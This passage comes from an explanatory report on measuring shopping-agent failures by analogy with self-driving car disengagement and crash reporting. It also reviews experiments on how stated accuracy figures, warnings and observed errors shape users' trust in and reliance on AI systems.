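| Immobilisation | A stuck run: the agent makes no progress for a set time, and a person has to restart or finish the task | A stuck car blocks traffic, while a stuck agent usually delays only its user |
| Hard braking | An undo: the user or the agent cancels, returns or restores something soon after the agent acted | People also undo actions that were correct |
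| System failure with a takeover | An intervention within a few minutes of a logged malfunction, such as a crashed tool or an expired login | Many of an agent's mistakes leave no error in the log |
| Crash | An incident, in which somebody suffered harm | Nothing like an airbag sensor detects the harm |
| Miles travelled | Consequential actions, such as purchases, bookings, sent messages and deletions | A mile is a fixed length, while one purchase can cost $5 and another $5,000 |

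The details required in California's immobilisation reports would transfer quite well to agents. Companies have to state how long the car was stopped, what they tried before a person moved it, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars were stuck close together. An agent's maker could record how long the run was stuck, what the agent tried, whether it left something half done, and whether many other runs got stuck at the same time. If a large shop redesigned its checkout page, thousands of runs might fail within an hour. The maker would want to treat these failures as one event that affected many runs, as San Francisco should treat the power cut.

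To count undos, the maker has to set an arbitrary threshold, like the 5 metres per second squared used for hard braking. The maker could count any purchase that the user or the agent cancels within 24 hours, and leave out items removed from the cart before payment.

Undo counts miss mistakes that can't be reversed, a weakness that braking counts don't share. If an agent buys non-refundable tickets, its users can't undo the purchase, so a reckless agent could have fewer undos than a careful one. The maker should therefore publish the share of actions that were irreversible alongside the undo rate. It should also count emails sent to the wrong person separately, because they can't be undone either.

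For cars, miles can serve as the denominator for every event in the table, but agents need more than one denominator. Stuck runs should be divided by tasks, because a run often gets stuck before the agent has bought or sent anything. Undos should be divided by the consequential actions that a user could still reverse, and wrong purchases should still be divided by purchases.

We also don't know whether stuck runs or undos predict serious harm. A maker could check whether releases, tasks or shops with more undos in one quarter have more harmful mistakes in the next. If they don't, undos may still be a good measure of annoyance.

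### Using compliance data to compare companies

Lin and colleagues treat California's disengagement reports as one case of a general mistake. A regulator collects data to keep an eye on companies, and then other people use the data to decide which company is best. The data can be perfectly accurate and still not support that conclusion. They describe several kinds of mismatch between what was measured and what people claim:

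- The event isn't the quality that people care about. A disengagement isn't a crash.
- The exposure is missing or differs between companies, as with federal crash counts that have no miles.
- The conditions differ. City streets aren't freeways.
- Companies detect, define or record events differently.
- The company that holds the data also has an interest in the result.

The last mismatch is hard to avoid, because outsiders seldom have the logs. Only Waymo could supply the mileage that made a proper comparison possible. Relying on a company for evidence is also risky. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown the video of the crash but paused it before the dragging.

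Lin and colleagues propose that anyone making a comparison first write an *evaluation contract*, which states the claim and the conditions the evidence must meet. They mention autonomous agents as another area where the problem arises, but don't work through an example. A contract for the claim that shopping agent A makes fewer wrong purchases than agent B might look like this.

| Part of the contract | What it would require |
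|---|---|
| Outcome | Wrong purchases under one written rule, not interruptions |
| Exposure | Completed purchases by each agent over the same months |
| Conditions | Similar shops, orders, users and approval settings, or separate results for each |
| Detection | The same kind of audit for both agents, with an estimate of the share of failures found |
| Independence | A statement of who held the logs and chose the comparison, and a way for an outsider to check |

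Turns per interruption would fail this contract at the first line.

The paper is an argument, not an experiment, so it doesn't show that writing a contract leads to better conclusions. Applying it strictly could also rule out useful comparisons, since even Waymo says there is no perfect comparison between its cars and human drivers. How much a mismatch matters depends partly on the size of the difference. Removing Waymo's adjustment for unreported injuries changes an 82% reduction to 73%, but the conclusion still holds. The gap between 20 and 11 turns per interruption is much less secure, because different supervision habits could explain all of it.

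### The case for collecting interventions anyway

Lin and colleagues want companies to keep collecting operational data, which they consider valuable for detecting incidents, debugging and improving systems. The best argument for recording interventions is that they are common enough to reveal a change quickly. A maker whose users interrupt 9% of turns needs about 12,000 turns from each of two releases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%. That estimate assumes that turns are independent, and it would be higher if a few users caused many of the interruptions. By comparison, detecting a halving of the example shopping agent's rate of wrong purchases took about 165,000 tasks per release.

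Interventions also come with an explanation of what went wrong. When a user stops an agent and writes "I said the refundable room", the maker can fix the problem before a less attentive user pays for the wrong room. Many of these events are near misses that incident databases will not record.

Intervention counts are more informative when a developer combines them with a separate measure of success. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, which makes it more plausible that the drop reflects a real improvement and not that people had stopped paying attention. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and the two figures cover different sets of sessions.

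A falling intervention rate can also mean that users have stopped checking the agent's work. This is probably the case if they approve everything and never interrupt while audits find as many wrong purchases as before. A maker that doesn't record interventions would miss this change.

To make the record useful, the maker should log what the agent was doing, whether the action had already taken effect, and whether the user was approving each step. It should count interruptions and refusals at the approval screen separately. It should also compare similar users, such as those with a similar number of past sessions. Anthropic's data come overwhelmingly from programming, where people can test the result, so a shopping agent's maker shouldn't assume that its own users' interruption rate will start at 5% and rise to 9%.

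Intervention rates make a poor target, however. A maker could raise its turns per interruption tomorrow by making the stop button harder to find.

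## How reported error rates change users' trust

A shopping agent's user can learn about its failures from a rate the maker states, such as 3 wrong orders per 1,000, from seeing an error, such as the wrong shoes in the cart, or from suffering harm, such as losing $200 on a nonrefundable ticket. Researchers have tested how people react to stated rates and to errors they see, but usually with no more than about $10 at stake per person. Their results are therefore little evidence of how people react to a serious loss.

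Trust also differs from reliance. Trust is a user's belief that the agent will do well, and reliance is what the user actually leaves to it. A tired parent may doubt the agent and still let it order the groceries. Another user may trust it to choose good shoes but prefer to choose their own. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by recording whether people follow a system's answer or pay to use it.

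Users can trust or rely on an agent too much. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how well the agent performs, and reliance is appropriate when the user hands over the tasks the agent does well and checks or keeps the rest. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, add two steps before reliance, which are doubting an answer and checking it. A user can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the mistake. Nearly all the studies in their review measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly.

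Most of the evidence comes from tools that advise a person, who still makes the decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) points out that handing over a whole task differs from taking advice, because the system may also plan and carry out actions. Results from advice tools may therefore not apply to agents.

### Reactions to a stated accuracy

Most of these experiments state a model's accuracy, the share of answers it gets right. An accuracy of 87% is a failure rate of 13%.

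Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, while a simple machine-learning model was right 87% of the time. People who saw the model's answers were right 61.9% of the time, and those who were also told the model was 87% accurate were right 74.6% of the time.

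Lai and Tan then changed the number in that sentence to 70%, 60% or 50% and left the model's answers alone. People followed the model slightly less as the number fell. But even those who read "50%" followed it more often than people who saw no number, although a model that is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss. The effect disappeared when the sentence also explained that the model was correct "5 out of 10 times". (Lai and Tan call the share of answers that people followed "trust", but it is a measure of reliance.)

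People may have taken any accuracy figure as a sign that somebody had tested the model. Highlighting random words in a review also made people follow the model more, which fits this explanation. The low accuracy figures were false. The model was right 87% of the time throughout, so following it more helped people get more reviews right. Relying more on a model that really was right half the time would not have helped them.

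Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether a stated accuracy figure still affects trust after people have some experience with a model. They asked 1,994 people to predict, for 40 real speed dates, whether one person wanted to see the other again. Participants made each prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some saw no accuracy figure, and others read that the model had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases. The figures were true because the team had built four models with those accuracies, but all four made the same predictions about the 40 dates.

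People who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than the rest. Those who were told 60% or 70% behaved much like those who saw no figure, whereas a low figure had raised reliance with the hotel reviews. One possible reason is that people had useful information about the speed dates but had to guess about the hotel reviews.

Halfway through, everyone saw a screen saying that the model had got 80% of the first 20 dates right. The share of variation in how often people switched to the model's answer that was explained by its stated accuracy fell from 6.1% before this screen to 1.4% afterwards. For trust, which people rated from 1 to 10, the share fell from 4.9% to 0.8%. Offering a bonus of $0.10 for each correct answer made no significant difference.

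In a second experiment with 757 people, the model's stated accuracy was either 60% or 90%. Stated accuracy had no detectable effect after people saw a result of 55% on the screen, but it still had an effect after they saw a result of 100%. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, confirmed that the result on the screen affected both trust and reliance, whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

In these experiments, participants' "experience" of the model was a number on a screen, and they never learned which of its predictions were wrong. Yin and colleagues therefore showed that people give less weight to an old figure once they have a newer one from their own tasks. This is slightly different from showing that errors people see outweigh a stated rate.

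Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the same speed-dating task but gave each prediction a confidence score. The score changed how likely people thought the model was to be right, but it had no reliable effect on their self-reported trust or on how often they followed the model. The model's stated accuracy and its accuracy on the first 20 dates affected both. Rechkemmer and Yin warn that people relied too heavily on those 20 dates. A model that gets 16 of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 56% to 94%.

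### Warnings and descriptions of weaknesses

A maker can also tell users about an AI system's weaknesses without giving a rate. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in Britain an AI system's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. Each person first read one of five introductions. One had no examples, one had examples of confident predictions, one had examples of unconfident predictions, and one had an example of each. The fifth also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer.

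Showing people this weakness had a small and inconsistent effect. It changed how they rated individual cases, mainly in comparison with the introduction that had no examples. It did not change their overall trust in the system once the team had adjusted for differences between the groups. People's ratings also didn't get closer to the AI's real performance over the 15 cases, which isn't very surprising, because nobody told them which assessments were wrong.

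Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the AI's actual performance, compared with 3% for the introduction. Part of that gap arises because the AI's actual performance differed between the sets. But for the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6% of the variation and the introduction 5%. The study measured only opinions, so it can't show whether the introductions would have changed how much anyone relied on the AI.

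General warnings seem to do even less. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who saw no notice. In another study, a warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the false claims they read. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better. In one study covering three kinds of task, they helped people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately.

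An overall failure rate is more like the general warning, since users can learn from it how often the agent fails but not when to check its work. A rate for each type of task is closer to a description of where the agent fails.

### Reactions to seen errors

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how much less people will pay for an AI tool after watching it make mistakes. The tool drew diagrams from written instructions. Each of 577 American adults watched it attempt ten diagrams with one, three or five errors (error rates of 10%, 30% and 50%), then saw a summary of the results.

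People then bid on a series of new diagrams for the chance to use the tool, which earned them $0.50 each time it drew a diagram correctly. For each diagram, a computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price, not their bid, and used the tool. People do best under these rules by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth, because a lower bid could make them miss a price they would gladly pay, and a higher bid could make them overpay.

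Average bids fell as people saw more errors, and both drops were statistically significant. The table compares the bids with the average reward someone could expect if the tool kept failing at the same rate.

| Errors seen in ten tasks | Average bid | Expected reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 | $0.18 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 | $0.11 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 | $0.04 |

When the number of errors rose from one to five, the expected reward fell by $0.20 but the average bid fell by only $0.06. At face value, this means people reacted too little to the extra errors. They also bid less than the expected reward at every error rate, and the shortfall was largest for the most reliable tool.

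However, the expected reward is only a rough benchmark. People wrote their own instructions in the bidding stage, so their success depended on their skill as well as the tool. Some may have bid low because they dislike gambling. Bids also had to stay below $0.50, although this probably had little effect.

Ten tasks are also weak evidence about a tool, so a rational person would combine them with what they already believed about AI. If those earlier beliefs carried as much weight as about 23 more tasks, cutting the bid by $0.06 would be exactly right. We don't know how much weight people gave their earlier beliefs, so the small fall doesn't prove they were irrational.

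Other evidence suggests that people adjust their trust in an AI too slowly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks but stayed fixed within each one. People adjusted their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. If the results should have raised an estimate from 60% to 70%, a typical person raised it to about 65%.

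People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. When someone's final estimate for one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. These estimates were the main influence on whether people accepted the AI's answer. If an agent is excellent at ordering groceries, users could therefore trust it more than they should to book flights.

### Easy mistakes and corrections

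Bids averaged $0.23 after mistakes on easy diagrams and $0.25 after mistakes on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected mistakes on easy diagrams to put people off more, because a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable.

An earlier study, *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022), tested 225 people with fictional AI systems that sorted shoppers' sentences by whether they were about a laptop or a jacket. Three of the systems had the same accuracy, 73%, but made mistakes on different sentences. People judged a system less accurate if it got easy sentences wrong, such as one asking for pockets and a hood, than if it got ambiguous ones wrong.

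The two results may be compatible, because one study measured what people believed about a system and the other measured what they would pay for it. In the diagram experiment too, easy mistakes had a significant effect on how useful people expected AI to be to them. Easy mistakes may therefore lower trust without lowering reliance much. Anthis and colleagues did find that easy mistakes lowered bids among people who rarely or never read about AI and had seen five errors, but the analysis was exploratory, so this result needs a separate test.

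Correcting a system's errors can lower users' trust in it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan had people review a system that drew boxes around objects in photographs. Some only marked its answers as right or wrong, while others corrected the boxes. The people who made corrections thought the system was less accurate, although its accuracy was the same for everyone. Telling people that the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference.

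The effect did not appear when people adjusted a list of words that indicated a paragraph's topic, where the right choice is partly a matter of opinion. A shopping agent that asks users to correct wrong sizes might lose some of their trust, while one that asks about their taste in shoes might not. A maker that adds a correction form to improve its count of failures should check whether the form lowers trust.

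Users can react only to errors they notice, and the people Mittal and colleagues surveyed expected more serious failures to be harder to notice.

### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm aversion* is a tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it does better than a person. The term comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five studies with more than 2,300 people in total. In the first, people used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done on their course. A statistical model made the same predictions.

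Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose whether their own predictions or a model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. Beforehand, one group saw how accurate their own predictions were, another saw how accurate the model's were, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. People who had seen how accurate the model was were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform a person. The researchers argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

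One reason may be that people expect humans, but not algorithms, to learn from their mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found evidence for this in seven studies. Telling people that an algorithm could learn made them less likely to avoid it. If an agent's failure rate has fallen over several releases, its maker might therefore gain trust by publishing the earlier rates too, though nobody has shown that this works for agents.

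Later research casts doubt on the idea that people dislike algorithms in general. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan, people preferred AI when they considered it more capable than a human and the task didn't need a personal approach, as in predicting sales. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this aversion depends heavily on context and often results from how researchers study it.

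But these reviews mostly cover whether people prefer AI or humans for a task, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people respond after seeing an algorithm make mistakes. Someone who likes AI in general can still stop using it after one bad order.

Studies also define aversion differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counted every rejection of correct advice from an algorithm as aversion, and found rates of 45.1% among the general public and 44.4% at the West Point military academy. People might reject correct advice because they dislike algorithms or because they think the advice is wrong.

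The experiments on error rates offer more direct evidence, and in them reliance did not collapse after a few mistakes. Bids for the diagram tool fell by less than a quarter as the number of errors rose from one to five. In the speed-dating experiments, an exploratory analysis suggested that people trusted the model more after learning that it had done better than they had. The exception was a model that did much worse than its stated accuracy.

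The studies may disagree partly because they gave people different kinds of choices. Dietvorst and colleagues made participants commit to one method for all ten predictions, while the speed-dating participants could accept or reject each prediction. Yin and colleagues note that Dietvorst's team later found people more willing to rely on an algorithm if they could make small adjustments to its predictions. An agent with an approval screen gives users similar control, so they may tolerate more errors from it than from one that works without their review.

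### Regret over competent actions

Even when an agent does a job competently, the user may wish it had checked before acting. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this *delegation regret*. They observed it in 20 computer science students who used the agent program OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
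|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which version of an assignment to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students named it as a problem that the agent sent the email without showing them a draft, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The assignment check had higher stakes, but the agent only gave an answer, which the student could verify before submitting anything.

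At least one student had explicitly told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have paused for a review. Because the agent did what the student had asked for and allowed, the email was not a failure in the sense used here, and even a perfectly accurate count of failures would not reflect the student's regret.

Other students objected to smaller surprises. Eight of the 20 mentioned that the agent had saved the schedule as a file without telling them. Nobody was harmed, and the schedule was useful.

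The study is small, and the cause of the lower trust in the email task is uncertain. That task also had the lowest success rating, so lower quality could explain some of the difference. It differed from the assignment check in several ways, including whether the action was irreversible and whether another person would see the result, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which difference mattered most. The students used a test email account and had to use the agent for every task, so the study measured trust and preferences but not reliance.

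We also don't know whether the students would keep wanting to approve the agent's actions. None of them had used a comparable agent before, and more experienced Claude Code users let it run without approvals more often.

A maker could measure regret separately by asking a random sample of users, after an agent takes an irreversible action, whether they would have wanted to see it first. The share of respondents who say yes would be the regret rate, which the maker could publish beside the failure rate. If the rate were high for emails and low for groceries, the maker would know to add a preview for emails. No study discussed here has tried this.

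Showing users an agent's plan in advance doesn't always protect their trust. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which an agent drew up a plan before it booked flights or made credit card payments. This worked when the plan was good and users stayed involved, but plans that only looked plausible easily damaged users' trust.

Users can lose something that a failure rate doesn't measure, even when they approve of every action an agent takes. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites research in which people who published AI-written text felt less ownership of it. Similarly, someone who enjoys choosing presents may enjoy Christmas less if a shopping agent chooses them, even if it makes no mistakes.

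### Whether publishing a rate improves reliance

A published failure rate could make users rely on an agent less without helping them judge when to rely on it. Suppose an agent gets 1 in 1,000 grocery orders wrong and 1 in 20 travel bookings. A user who gives it 90 grocery orders and 10 bookings can expect about 0.6 mistakes on average, most of them in the bookings.

If the maker publishes only the overall rate, about 6 mistakes per 1,000 tasks for this mix, a worried user might check every second task. Those 50 checks would catch about 0.3 mistakes on average, assuming that a check always finds the mistake. A user who sees separate rates for each type of task might check only the 10 bookings and catch 0.5 mistakes on average.

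The experiments show clearly that a stated figure can change how much people rely on a system, but there is much weaker evidence that it helps them choose when to rely on it. In the first speed-dating experiment, all participants saw the same predictions, so the model was equally accurate for everyone on these dates. Those who read that it was 95% accurate still relied on it more than those who read that it was 60% accurate.

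The hotel reviews provide some evidence on the other side. People who saw the model's true accuracy followed its correct answers significantly more often than its wrong ones, while people who saw only its answers did not. But random highlighting also produced a significant difference, so it is unclear why the accuracy figure helped. People who saw that figure still got only 74.6% of the reviews right, when following the model every time would have given them 87%.

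The best-supported advice on format is to use whole numbers of events, such as "3 wrong orders in 1,000", and to give a separate rate for each type of task, but the evidence for both is thin. Lai and Tan tested "out of 10" wording only for accuracies of 50% and 60%, and a rate as low as 3 in 1,000 might affect people differently.

There is even less evidence on severity, because most of the experiments treated all errors as equally bad. The kind of error does seem to matter. Papenmeier and colleagues cite a study of an AI that found meeting requests in emails, in which users thought a version that avoided missing requests was more accurate than one that avoided false alarms. But these studies don't show how users would respond to separate counts of minor and serious mistakes.

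Reporting an agent's error rate alongside the human error rate for the same task may help users more than reporting the agent's rate alone. If people judge a model against their own performance, as the speed-dating data suggest, then "3 wrong orders in 1,000" is hard to interpret without knowing how often people order the wrong thing themselves. An unfair comparison that flatters the agent could lead users to rely on it too much.

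The maker also has a practical reason not to publish an optimistic test figure. In the speed-dating experiments, people lost trust in a model that fell well short of its stated accuracy, even when it had outperformed them.

However, ordinary users may take a long time to discover such a shortfall. The experiments used systems that were often wrong, so people could learn something from 10 or 20 tasks. If an agent gets 3 orders in 1,000 wrong, someone who places 100 orders a year has a 74% chance of seeing no wrong order that year, so experience would do little to correct a misleading figure for most users. But about 3% of users would see a mistake in their first ten orders, and to them the agent would appear to fail at least 33 times as often as it does. A stated rate might be most useful to those users, if they believe it.

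None of these experiments gave people a failure rate for a consumer agent that was spending their own money. An agent's maker could test this by randomly showing users no rate, an overall rate, or a rate for each type of task, then recording which tasks they delegated, which they checked, and how many mistakes got through. If users who saw a rate delegated fewer tasks of every kind, the rate only lowered their reliance. Their reliance became more appropriate if, for example, the agent made more mistakes with flights than with groceries, and they started checking flights but kept delegating groceries.
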